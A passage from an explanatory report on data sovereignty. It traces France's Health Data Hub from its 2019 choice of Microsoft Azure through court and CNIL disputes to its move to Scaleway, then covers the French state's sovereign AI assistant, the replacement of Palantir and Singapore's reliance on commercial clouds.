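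The intrusion was a security failure, but it would have harmed nobody if the file's contents had matched its label. Apparently nobody had compared the file with the real register in 28 years, though a computer could have done so in minutes. The PDPC's revised guide on synthetic data, published 17 days after the announcement, recommends using artificial records for testing to prevent this kind of harm. However, the guide is for organisations under the PDPA, which does not cover public agencies such as the land authority.

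These cases matter for Singapore's plan to share data with charities, some of which do the same work as Cap emploi. A charity with a login to the ministry's system could lose far more data than one that receives only a short list of its own clients and deletes it on time.

### Why the Health Data Hub chose Microsoft

France's longest argument about data security is over the Health Data Hub, which has had no publicly known leak. The team preparing the Hub reviewed possible hosts and chose Microsoft's cloud, Azure, in February 2019, five months before Parliament passed the law on the Hub. Slides from November 2019, published in Health Data Hub (2024), list the criteria as security, functions and performance, and cost and time. The government did not hold a competitive tender, as Marchandon reported for Reuters.

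The servers were in Europe, but the objection was that American law could still reach the data. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US intelligence agencies can require American technology companies to hand over the communications and data of foreigners abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators with a warrant demand data that an American company stores in another country. Encryption gives only limited protection, because a server generally has to decrypt records to analyse them.

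Pseudonymisation also helps less. An intelligence agency that wanted a French minister's medical history would know his date of birth and home town, and could probably learn the dates of his hospital stays from the newspapers. The calculation for Claire applies to him too. A foreign agency could therefore learn a good deal about particular people from the SNDS, though it might well have easier ways to get the same information.

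### The court and the CNIL, 2020–2026

In July 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the Privacy Shield transfer agreement because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Associations, software companies and doctors' unions then asked the Conseil d'État to suspend the Hub's work on Azure. The CNIL told the court that companies subject to American law should stop hosting this data.

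The urgent-applications judge refused the request on 13 October 2020. He accepted that nobody could rule out an American request that Microsoft would have to obey. But the contract kept the data in Europe, the records were pseudonymised, and the Hub was supporting research on Covid-19 during the epidemic. The judge ordered the Hub to strengthen its contract with Microsoft and to keep working on protections under the CNIL's supervision until a lasting solution was available.

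The health minister, Olivier Véran, had by then accepted that the Hub should move. In a written question to the Assemblée nationale, a deputy recalled Véran's 2020 promise of a European solution within 18 months at most. In early 2021 the CNAM's board refused to send the Hub a copy of the SNDS, and deputies raised this at an Assemblée nationale hearing that year. Marchandon writes that the CNIL refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset, but the Hub formally withdrew its request in January 2022, before the CNIL had ruled.

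On 21 December 2023, the CNIL authorised a smaller project, a warehouse called EMC2 that the Hub had agreed to build to supply data for the European Medicines Agency's studies of medicines. It would link records from a few hospitals with SNDS data on the same patients. A review led by the state's digital directorate had found no European host that met the Hub's requirements, and moving the project would have delayed it for years. The European Commission had also approved a new agreement on data transfers to the United States that July. The CNIL regretted the lack of a suitable European host and limited its authorisation to three years to leave time for a move.

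French cloud companies and others challenged the decision. In March 2024 the urgent-applications judge refused to suspend it, finding no urgency. *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026) reports that, as of early February 2026, the Conseil d'État had heard a challenge to the lawfulness of hosting on Azure but had not ruled. By then the question was mostly one of timing, because the government was about to leave Microsoft anyway.

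### The move to Scaleway

A May 2024 law on the digital economy requires public bodies with particularly sensitive data to choose cloud providers that protect it from access by non-European authorities. ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* reported that the law would require the Hub to move, and that a new environment should be ready by summer 2026. But Guardans notes that the decree needed to implement the law was more than a year overdue by February 2026. That month, after a group of experts had found a direct move feasible, the government dropped the temporary host.

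On 23 April 2026 the Hub chose Scaleway, a French company in the Iliad telecoms group, after a two-and-a-half-month selection process with more than 350 technical requirements. Health Data Hub's *La Plateforme des données de santé engage sa migration* (2026) acknowledges that every candidate met only some of the needs, and that the Hub and Scaleway still had to build certain security options. Damien Lucas, chief executive of Scaleway, said that "a credible and competitive European alternative does exist". He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the Hub's decision supports it.

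According to Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*, Scaleway held the certificate that France requires for hosting health data but was still pursuing SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for sensitive data. SecNumCloud's rules require protection from foreign legal demands, and PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that they effectively exclude American providers. Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub* concluded that the technical criteria had apparently mattered more than already having the qualification. Because Scaleway is French, it avoids most of the problem with American law, but only the qualification would show that the state's experts have examined its defences.

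Pulse+IT's *France moving Health Data Hub to sovereign cloud provider* (2026) reported in June that Scaleway would replace Azure early in 2027. By early December 2026, there was no sign that the move was complete. The CNIL's authorisation for EMC2 also expires around early 2027, which leaves little room for further delay.

### Whether the dispute was worth it

Defenders of the 2019 choice of Microsoft mainly cite speed. A machine-learning platform needs storage that grows on demand, graphics processors and close control over what each user can do, and Microsoft could supply all of it at once. The review behind the 2023 authorisation still found no European equivalent. The Hub says that French and European services have improved rapidly only in recent years, and that it had planned for a possible change of host since 2019. It studied how to leave Azure in November 2019 and analysed its cloud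 needs in June 2020. Moving also costs money and occupies engineers who could be helping researchers.

Critics can cite one of Microsoft's French executives, who told a Sénat inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened. Critics also have a point about dependence. A minister promised that the Hub would leave Azure within 18 months, but it was still there more than five years later, even though it had studied how to leave before he made the promise.

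The risk of American access was real but small, and nobody has shown that such access happened. The delays are better documented. Microsoft's speed helped little while the dispute kept the main database at the CNAM, where researchers faced long waits. A French host with fewer functions might have been slower in 2019 but still given researchers the full SNDS years earlier. The Hub could also have kept Azure for small projects while paying a European company to build what was missing, which is roughly what it is doing with Scaleway now.

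Both sides sometimes expect too much from the choice of host. Moving records to a French company limits what an American court can order, but it doesn't protect against stolen logins or excessive access rights, which caused the breaches at France Travail and in the bank register. A migration can also create new weaknesses while staff rebuild the security controls.

### The state's assistant, Palantir and hospital records

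In June 2026 the French government extended the same concern to other software. Prime Minister Lecornu announced a shared "sovereign" AI assistant for about a million state officials, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026). *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported that the state was barring officials from tools such as ChatGPT and giving them a French model instead, to protect sensitive data. The ban addresses sharing that no committee reviews, such as when an official pastes a claimant's letter into a foreign chatbot for a summary and so sends the claimant's details abroad. But the ban depends on the quality of the French assistant, because if it is noticeably worse, some officials will use the banned tools on their own phones, where the state can't see it.

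Lecornu also announced that the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would replace Palantir's data analysis software with software from ChapsVision, a French company. The DGSI had used Palantir since 2016, and Palantir had announced a three-year renewal the previous December. Intelligence services generally run such software on their own servers, so an American warrant is probably a smaller worry here than it was for the Hub. The greater risk is that a foreign supplier could raise its price, stop updates or come under pressure from its own government while French investigators depended on it. Lecornu said that France could not accept "new strategic dependencies" in digital technology.

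The September pact between ministers and French software groups sets a similar test. According to numerique.gouv.fr, participants must have their headquarters and industrial capacity in France and must not be subject to other countries' extraterritorial rules. The pact's stated aim is to develop French and European products, yet a company headquartered in Germany couldn't join. The headquarters requirement looks more like industrial policy, since a rule against foreign legal access would protect records just as well without it.

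France is also less strict about hospitals than about the national platform. On 26 November 2026 the Cour des comptes reported on the 75 million euros of public money spent on hospitals' data warehouses. According to *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026), the auditors acknowledged progress but regretted that the work on sovereignty was incomplete, since the rules don't always require the highest level of protection for hosting. If American access to insurance claims justified seven years of dispute, hospitals' test results and doctors' notes seem to need at least as much protection.

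### Singapore's use of commercial clouds

Singapore has not had a comparable dispute, although its government relies heavily on American cloud companies. In 2018 it decided to move its less sensitive systems to commercial clouds. GovTech's *Federated Learning Deployment Guide* describes a system that the agency developed and tested in the Government Commercial Cloud, using services from Amazon, which is subject to American law just as Microsoft is.

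The difference is partly legal. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU, which gave French associations and companies grounds to sue. The PDPA also restricts transfers abroad, but that rule doesn't bind public agencies, so a Singaporean who objected to Amazon as a host would have much weaker grounds to sue. Singapore also has fewer alternatives, because no local company could match the large American providers.

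Singapore's government concentrates on how agencies use the cloud. It decides which systems may go there, and GovTech's *Annual Report 2024/2025* says that its Government Cybersecurity Operations Centre has extended its monitoring to cloud systems. These measures address the failures behind most known breaches, but a foreign legal order could still force a host to hand over data, a risk the government seems to accept for less sensitive data. The land authority's test file was on an IBM-managed cloud, but it would have held the same 70,000 real records if a Singaporean company had hosted it.
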